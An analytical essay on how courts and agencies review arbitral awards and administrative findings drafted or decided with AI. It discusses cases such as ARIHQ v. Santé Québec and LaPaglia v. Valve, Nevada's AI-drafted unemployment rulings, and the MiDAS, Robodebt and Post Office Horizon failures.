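In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because of the arbitrator's use of AI, apparently the first publicly reported case of its kind. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes the decision, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. A care provider had claimed C$1,225,000 in pay from a Quebec health authority. The authority argued that the provider had missed a 90-day deadline for bringing the dispute, and in August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim on that ground.

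Every legal source in the award was fictitious, including an article attributed to a real professor, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. The court held that a mistake of law, even about a rule of public policy, would not justify annulment. But it found that Jeanniot had more likely than not delegated his decision to an AI tool, which broke the required procedure. It did not need an expert to establish that he had used AI. The court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within sixty days.

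Jeanniot gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*. He said he had assessed the facts and written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted he had not checked the authorities.

If that is true, a person decided the case and the AI tool only supplied bad citations. Fictitious sources prove that nobody checked the text, but they are weaker evidence about who made the decision. The court answered that the award's reasoning relied on no other authorities, so the failure was serious enough to undermine confidence in the result. It said an award might survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minor. That distinction seems sensible, because a party can't be expected to prove what an arbitrator was thinking.

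The case offers less help with findings of fact. Anyone with a legal database can find out that a court decision does not exist, but if an AI system misread the site diary and the arbitrator did not notice, the award would look normal. An American court might also be less willing to intervene. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough".

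### LaPaglia v. Valve

*LaPaglia v. Valve* raised the question in a federal court in California. LaPaglia, a customer of the company that runs the Steam game store, lost in arbitration and asked the court to vacate the award, partly because he believed the arbitrator had used AI to decide the case. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes both sides' filings in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"*.

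LaPaglia's lawyers pointed to statements in the award that did not appear in the evidence, including one that the children's game platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI system had written the Roblox paragraph, and got the answer that AI probably had. Valve replied that this was one paragraph of a 27-page award. It added that LaPaglia's own filing attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

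ChatGPT's answer is very poor evidence, since people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs. The facts from outside the record are better evidence, but an arbitrator could have found them online or misremembered them.

LaPaglia had a more promising precedent in *Move, Inc. v. Citigroup Global Markets* (2016), where a federal appeals court vacated an award because one of the arbitrators had falsely claimed to be a lawyer, although nobody could tell whether he had affected the outcome. Courts may therefore consider who made an award even when they won't review whether it is correct.

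The court did not rule on this argument. In December 2025 it dismissed the case because the amount in dispute did not exceed $75,000, as this kind of federal jurisdiction requires. The contractor's $90,000 would be enough if he and the owner came from different states, but someone who loses a small consumer case would normally have to go to a state court.

### Must an arbitrator be human?

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 does not define "arbitrator". *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) argues that the word meant a human being at the time and that courts should keep that meaning. It adds that words such as "corruption" and "misconduct" in section 10 make sense only for people. On this view, two companies may agree to accept a computer's decision, just as they may agree to toss a coin, but a court cannot confirm the result as an arbitral award.

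Others disagree. Imre Szalai, a law professor, stresses that merchants promoted the Act because they wanted efficient ways to settle disputes, and thinks the Act's concept of arbitration is flexible enough to include AI. Dimitrios Ioannidis also argues that federal law does not prohibit AI arbitrators. Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but concludes that each state may therefore decide whether to allow arbitration by machine.

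Evans probably has the better argument about the text, at least before judges who read old statutes by their original meaning. He is less convincing when he relies on *Hall Street*. That decision limited what parties may ask a court to do, not whom they may choose to decide their dispute. Section 5 of the Act requires courts to follow the parties' chosen method of appointing an arbitrator.

His point about section 10 matters whatever the word meant in 1925. The Act lets courts overlook most mistakes in an award because they can check that the arbitrator was honest and fair. An AI system can get the facts badly wrong without anyone behaving dishonestly, so those checks would miss most of its failures. Applying section 10 to a fully automated award would leave the parties with very little review.

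A ruling for Evans would not necessarily free the loser, because the winner could sue on the contract instead. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), a government transport contract left the measurement of distances to an army officer, and the Supreme Court treated his measurements as final unless there was fraud or a mistake gross enough to imply bad faith. Construction contracts often give an architect or engineer similar power. A court might extend this rule to a finding by software, though it would be hard to say when a program's mistake implies bad faith.

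French law is clearer for domestic disputes, because Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. A French builder and homeowner therefore could not appoint Arbitrus. The code does not expressly extend that article to international arbitration, but Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an international award under Article 1520 if an AI system had effectively decided the case, because the arbitrator would have failed to carry out the mandate.

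A human signature would not be enough in either country if the signer had no real part in the decision. Evans asks whether the arbitrator had the evidence, expertise, time and freedom to reject the draft. He concludes that the AAA's process passes this test, and as written it does. Whether it passes in a particular case depends on what the arbitrator did with the file, and the AAA's rules make that very hard to find out.

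In January 2026 California's Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. Horton told Bloomberg Government that federal law might override a state's complete ban on using AI in arbitration.

### What consent justifies between businesses

Consent is a good reason for narrow review when both sides understand the bargain. A contractor and a developer may reasonably prefer a decision in two months for $2,500 to a more careful one that takes a year and costs $50,000. A mistake could help or hurt either of them. They don't have to believe that the AI system is more accurate than a judge, so consent can justify deference that the evidence on accuracy does not yet support.

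That reasoning works best if the errors favor each side equally, so that neither group gains overall. Suppose a system decides 100 disputes of $90,000 each between owners and contractors and gets ten wrong. If eight of the errors favor owners and two favor contractors, contractors as a group lose a net $540,000. A contractor who accepts the risk of an occasional mistake has not obviously accepted that pattern, and he can't detect it from his own award. The AAA could detect it, which is a strong reason for it to publish results by type of party.

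The timing of consent also matters. Under the AAA's rules, the owner can decline after the claim arrives, when he knows what is in dispute and whether the outcome depends on two conflicting experts. Deciding then is much better than being bound by a clause he signed three years earlier, before construction began.

Consent to an AI draft with human review is also narrower than consent to a machine's decision. If the arbitrator signs without reading the evidence, the contractor has not received what he agreed to. Courts should be willing to hear that complaint, even though they will not hear a complaint that the arbitrator believed the wrong expert.

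### Consumers and employees

The Supreme Court enforces arbitration clauses even in contracts that few people negotiate, such as those for phone service or a new job, and even when the clauses bar class actions. It did so against phone customers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and against employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Under those decisions, a person can give up a jury and nearly all review of the facts with a click.

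The law may treat a customer's acceptance of a standard-form arbitration clause as consent, but that is a poor reason to protect an AI system's finding from review. The company writes the clause, chooses the provider and gets most of the savings. It may also have thousands of similar disputes, while the customer has one and probably doesn't know the clause exists. Evans proposes that any law allowing AI arbitration should require specific, informed agreement, and that a standard-form clause should not count. He also suggests reserving some cases, such as employment discrimination claims, for human arbitrators.

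Older clauses may not even provide formal consent to AI. Valve's agreement promised "a neutral arbitrator" and a written statement of reasons, and LaPaglia argued that customers would expect a person to decide the case and write the reasons. That seems a fair reading of a contract that did not mention AI.

Companies can reply that customers often have no other practical remedy. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $400 refund, and a free AI decision within a week could help many customers. This is a good reason to offer the service, but it doesn't explain why the customer should have to accept a wrong decision.

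A company could agree in advance to be bound by an AI system's decision and let the customer choose whether to accept it after seeing the result. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and insurers, already works this way. Its final decision binds the company if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court. With AI decisions on the same terms, the company would resolve most disputes quickly, and no customer would lose the right to have a court re-examine the facts because of a clause they had never read.

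## Proposed standards of review and the problem of repeated errors

A contractor who agrees to AI arbitration accepts narrow review before he knows whether it will hurt him. Someone whose unemployment benefits depend on an AI-drafted ruling has usually made no such agreement, so a legislature or court has to decide how closely a reviewer may examine the facts. Three recent proposals would set very different standards.

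### De novo review of AI-influenced findings

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, argues for the closest review in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*. He suggests that if a trial judge uses generative AI in reaching a decision, the appeals court could decide every part of it afresh. That would include the findings of fact, rulings on evidence and damages, on which appeals courts normally defer to the trial judge.

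Schlegel asks, "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" He argues that the usual reasons for deference, such as the trial judge's chance to observe the witnesses, may disappear when AI does the work. If the judge has an AI system weigh the transcript, the appeals court can weigh the same transcript just as well. The appeals court usually can't examine the training data, so a bias in a damages figure might not show up in the record.

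His idea would change less in Louisiana than elsewhere. The state's appeals courts can review facts in civil cases, as they could when *Parsons v. Bedford* was decided, and they already decide a case anew if a serious legal error has tainted the fact-finding and the record is complete. In federal court, Rule 52 would be an obstacle where a judge found the facts, and the re-examination clause would be one where a jury did. If a federal juror secretly asked a chatbot about the membrane, for example, the remedy would be a new trial.

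Schlegel concedes that de novo review would give appeals courts more work and could slow them down. Deciding when to apply it is a harder problem. One judge might ask an AI system which expert to believe, while another asks it to put the exhibits in date order. AI has influenced both decisions, but only the first gives an appeals court much reason to decide the matter afresh. The rule would also discourage judges from disclosing their use of AI, because only those who disclosed it would lose deference.

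### People only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) would usually let an AI system decide every case on its own and have a person review only those that somebody appeals. Their examples come mostly from medicine.

This design reserves expert time for the cases that need it, and it lets the person affected supply information that the system lacks. For example, an algorithm that ranks patients for kidney transplants may sensibly factor in how far the organ has to travel, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii because it is so far from the mainland. Psychologists call such rare and decisive facts "broken-leg cues", after an imagined professor who is predicted by a formula to go to the movies but has just broken a leg. The studies of overrides also suggest that people improve on a model mainly when they have information it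 lacks.

Cohen and colleagues would vary the standard of review with the complaint. If the question is only about accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, the reviewer would correct only clear errors. If the complaint is that the model is unfair or badly specified, reviewers could examine the whole model de novo. In the waterproofing dispute, a contractor who merely disagreed about the membrane would get review for clear error, while one who showed that the system always accepts the more expensive expert's opinion could get de novo review.

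Cohen and colleagues give the example of a hospital algorithm that used patients' past costs to measure their needs. Black patients had cost less to treat than others with the same needs, so the algorithm recommended less help for them. The researchers who discovered this in 2019 estimated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%. No patient could have seen the problem in their own file. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest sending similar appeals to one specialist team, which might notice a pattern.

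The proposal's weakness is that it depends on who appeals. To control costs, Cohen and colleagues consider charging fees, penalizing frivolous appeals or letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. They also suggest free help for appellants and payments for those who win. Any measure that discourages weak appeals will probably discourage some strong ones too, and the specialist team needs a steady supply of strong appeals to find a shared fault. If the team works for the organization that runs the system, it would also need protection like the jury-based rule for reviewers.

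### Deference to audit

Caputo would have courts look mainly at how an agency tests its AI system. The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's task, its data, its accuracy for different groups, its failures under stress tests and every later change. It would also record whether the people who review the system's output ever use their power to disagree.

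Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency met a defined set of standards and an independent auditor verified this. An agency that skipped the audit would face more skeptical review. Agencies have traditionally claimed deference for their expertise instead.

An audit is of little use once the system has changed, so Caputo adds a trigger for material changes. Suppose retraining shifts a disability-benefits model from relying mainly on work history to relying mainly on medical evidence. The approval rate might stay the same, but claimants would need to send in different documents. The agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. Small updates would only need to be logged.

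Audits are attractive mainly because they cost less. One audit can cover 100,000 decisions, whereas a reviewer who decides cases afresh has to work through each file. A good audit might also find a fault common to many cases before the system hurts anyone.

But an audit might not have caught the mistake in Catherine Taylor's background check, and Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine has the same gap. Caputo would let challengers win by identifying a specific flaw in the system, but the flaw in Taylor's case was in a single file. The presumption would be safer if it covered only how the system works and left people free to dispute the facts about themselves.

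The proposal also needs capable auditors. Caputo accepts that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots and that outside bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, would need more technical staff.

### Substantial evidence and AI-assisted findings

None of these proposals is law, so federal courts generally still apply the substantial-evidence test to findings from formal agency hearings. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended deference to agencies on questions of law but kept this test for findings of fact. Miller argues in *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) that the test is constitutional in cases about public rights, such as many benefits claims. The test also reflects the number of cases agencies hear, since the Social Security Administration alone hears more than 650,000 a year.

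The substantial-evidence test depends on what is in the record, regardless of whether a person or an AI system weighed it. Suppose an AI system drafts a finding that a worker quit her job, and an official signs it. Her employer testified that she quit, but her text messages suggest that he fired her. A court has to consider the messages too, but it will normally uphold the finding if a reasonable person could believe the employer, even if the AI system gave the messages almost no weight.

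An agency might also offer the AI system's output as the evidence. *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) gives some support for this. Michael Biestek applied for disability benefits, and an expert testified about how many jobs he could still do, relying partly on her own private surveys, which she declined to hand over. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence.

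By analogy, a vendor's refusal to reveal how its model works would not automatically disqualify the output. But Biestek's lawyer could question the expert about her methods, and nobody can question a bare score. If the score is the only evidence for a finding, a court would be deferring to a conclusion whose basis nobody can test.

Agencies normally also have to give reasons. Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, argues that courts cannot assess an AI adjudicator's reasoning the way they assess an administrative law judge's, and will need a new standard for its findings of fact. An AI system can write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A court could still check whether the documents support the explanation, which would catch invented evidence but not every misreading of real evidence.

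### AI-drafted rulings in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency has bought a Google-run tool to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reads the hearing evidence, checks state law and can produce a ruling in five minutes. The referee deciding the appeal must then sign off, and human review can add 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, the process takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the simplest cases may take longer than before.

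The contract requires at least 90% of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. If the tool barely met that standard, referees would have to catch a mistake in one of every ten drafts. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, though the director of the agency said it had fixed both problems. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, reports that the tool is now in use and that claimants cannot opt out.

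Further appeals go to a Board of Review and then to court. Under Nevada law (*NRS 612.530*, reproduced on Public.Law), the Board's findings of fact are conclusive if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. The state's courts treat this as a substantial-evidence test, according to an opinion on FindLaw. The same rule would presumably protect a finding that began as an AI draft, if the Board adopted it.

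Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, warned in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that a court might be unable to overturn a decision based on a hallucinated fact. Whether it could would depend on the other evidence. If the tool invented a resignation letter and nothing else suggested that the worker had quit, the finding would have no support and a court should reject it. If the employer had also testified that she quit, the court might uphold the finding on that testimony, even though the referee had relied on the invented letter.

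### Bills on reviewing automated findings

No known bill or rule expressly limits courts or other reviewers to narrow grounds when they examine automated findings, though a state benefits law or an agency's procedures could contain such a limit. Nevada's statute shows that a legislature can protect AI-drafted findings without mentioning AI.

Recent bills would mostly make automated decisions easier to challenge or override. California's SB 420 proposed a right to appeal certain automated decisions where technically feasible, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 420 (Padilla)* (2025). California's AB 1018 proposed letting people correct wrong personal information as well as appeal, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. In Australia, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require that people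 be able to override high-risk automated systems. It would also preserve existing ways to seek review, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

A plan for Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, may come closest to narrow review of a computed finding. The government intended to begin setting budgets in mid-2026 by assessing each person's needs and applying a method fixed in rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) explains that reviewers would check whether the assessment was accurate and whether the official applied the method correctly, and that they could order a replacement assessment.

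That is still fairly generous review of the facts about a person. However, if the assessment is accurate but the method produces too little money for someone with an unusual combination of needs, a reviewer apparently has to apply the same method again.

Guardian Australia reported a stricter version from an internal briefing, in which a computer program would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The briefing reportedly also said that the independent tribunal that hears appeals could not change a plan and could only send it back for another assessment. The department's published account differs, saying that the tribunal takes the place of the original decision-maker. If the briefing was right, someone who proved that a budget was wrong could get only a new assessment through the same process.

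### Why a rerun is not a second jury

When a judge orders a new trial, a different jury hears the case. It may also get the case wrong, but it has no particular reason to repeat the first jury's mistake. Running the same model again offers much less protection. Because a model's answers often vary a little between runs, a rerun can expose a chance error, but probably not one that comes from how the system handles a certain kind of file.

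Suppose the contractor's foreman writes the day before the month. The gardener dug his trench on May 2, and the foreman recorded the first water in the basement as "3/5", meaning May 3. The AI system reads this as March 5 and decides the water came in two months before the trench existed. Ten more runs would probably give the same answer and make the finding look more certain than it is. Another company's model might also misread the date, since different models' errors are correlated.

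A jury could also misread the dates in the site diary, though the contractor's lawyer could call the site foreman to explain them. The larger difference is that the system would repeat the mistake for every other contractor who writes dates that way, whereas a jury decides only one case.

Rerunning the system is therefore a poor remedy unless something relevant has changed, such as the document, the instructions or the model. Replacing the model can also introduce new faults, which is a good reason for Caputo's trigger. Someone who wins an appeal because of a misread date should get a new decision from a person, or at least from a system that has passed a test of reading dates.

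### An illustration with 100,000 decisions

Suppose an agency's AI system makes 100,000 decisions and 5,000 of them (5%) are wrong. If one in ten of the people affected by an error appeals, reviewers see 500 of the errors. Assume that de novo review corrects 80% of those and narrow review corrects 20%.

| What happens | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow review of the appeals | 100 | 4,900 |
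| De novo review of the appeals | 400 | 4,600 |
| No appeals, but the agency finds one fault behind 2,000 errors and decides those files again correctly | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The choice of standard matters a great deal to the 300 people who would win only under de novo review, although the net gain would be somewhat smaller because reviewers would also overturn some correct decisions. But under either standard, more than nine in ten errors would remain uncorrected, mostly because nobody appealed. For de novo review alone to correct 2,000 errors, half of the people with wrong decisions would have to appeal.

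The standard of review also affects the chance of finding the fault. If the appeals are typical, about 200 of the 500 involve the fault. De novo review would correct roughly 160 of those and narrow review roughly 40. An office that recorded the reason for each correction would see a pattern in even 40 similar ones, but the pattern might go unnoticed in 160 if each reviewer corrected only a single file. Narrow review also makes the fault harder to find because a reviewer who upholds a plausible but wrong finding records no error.

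Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that benefits agencies cannot rely on a few plaintiffs to show whether mass decisions are fair. They want agencies to measure whether people or automated systems are more likely to deny benefits wrongly. Automated systems might sometimes do better. In 2023, nearly half of officials' food-assistance denials were improperly decided or lacked adequate notice.

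When a reviewer finds a shared fault, someone must also decide what to do about the other files. Caputo points out that setting aside every decision could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the fault never affected. He suggests that courts may often do better to send the problem back to the agency and leave the decisions in force in the meantime. That could be very hard on people who wrongly lost their benefits, and he accepts that a court may need to set decisions aside if a system has systematically denied eligible claimants.

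In most cases the agency could search for the affected files and reopen them without waiting for appeals. Courts have little need for a duty to search for and reopen other cases after a bad verdict, because one jury's mistake is weak evidence that another jury made the same one.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud. It compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. The system could treat a late or missing answer as proof of fraud, even when the questionnaire had gone to an online account the claimant no longer used. Michigan then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

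Ho and colleagues report that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93%. That rate came from the state's first review, which covered about 22,000 of the automated findings. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2018 that a later, fuller review found an error rate of about 85%. In another group of roughly 22,600 cases, in which staff took some part in the decision, about 44% of the findings were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, an error rate of 44% would be unacceptable in a court.

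Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, depended on a simple arithmetic mistake. People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks. The government divided their annual income from tax records evenly across the year and treated any mismatch with what they had reported as a sign that it had overpaid them.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The government would then tell her she owed money unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise. Sheehy and Ng put the number of people with incorrect debt calculations at more than 450,000.

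Robodebt's victims had access to something close to de novo review. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide benefit cases afresh, held that averaging income did not by itself prove a debt. The department accepted those decisions without appealing to a higher court, but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't normally publish decisions at that level, so other people had little chance of learning about them.

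The government did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. It later agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.8 billion in debts. Each earlier successful appeal had corrected one person's debt but left the method in place. A rule requiring the department to stop averaging, or to explain itself publicly, after it lost the first few appeals might have spared hundreds of thousands of people.

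### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The worst British example involved courts and juries. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible. British courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

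Lee Castleton and Seema Misra both blamed the software for their shortfalls. In 2007, in a civil case without a jury, a judge found that Castleton's shortfall of nearly £26,000 was real and ordered him to pay it, along with legal costs of about £321,000. In 2010 a jury convicted Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

These cases complicate the claim that a second jury brings a fresh judgment. New jurors in Misra's case would have heard the same evidence from the same system. Many branch operators also said the Post Office had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Without knowing that other operators were having trouble, independent fact-finders could keep making the same mistake.

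The rules of evidence made the problem worse. From 1984, a party using computer evidence in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was impractical. Courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Branch operators could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults.

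More than 500 claimants finally sued together. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The combined case allowed experts to examine the system's fault records, which would usually have cost far more than one defendant could afford. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

The Ministry of Justice began reconsidering the presumption in January 2025, when it asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material generated by software. It suggested leaving out ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs, since requiring proof that every phone worked could bring trials to a halt. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues had sent the ministry a narrower proposal that a party relying on a computer would first have to disclose the computer's known faults.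 That seems a sensible minimum for an AI system's findings too, because the deployer usually has the fault records and the person disputing the finding doesn't.

In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, goes further for government decisions. Sales suggests that if a public authority cannot explain how its automated system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and have a human official take it again. This would nearly reverse the presumption that harmed the branch operators. Sales's approach may be too strict for a system that has performed well in independent tests but that nobody can fully explain, and Caputo's audits would give courts a way to make an exception.

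### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

Insurers' denials of care show how little an appeal rate can reveal about unchallenged decisions. KFF, a health research organization, found in its latest analysis that Medicare Advantage insurers decided about 53 million requests for advance approval in 2024 and fully or partly denied about 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 81% of the denials that were appealed.

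The appeal rate is much higher than the 0.2% alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit, which concerned a narrower group of patients. The KFF figures don't show which denials involved AI.

As in that lawsuit, the appealed denials are not a random sample, so an 81% reversal rate does not mean that 81% of all denials were wrong. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

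In a 2022 report, the federal health department's inspector general examined 250 randomly chosen denials of advance approval from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The figure is old and the sample was small, but it is more useful than a figure drawn from appeals because it did not depend on who had appealed. An agency or insurer could check a few hundred randomly chosen decisions every month, record the cause of each error and search for other files with the same fault.
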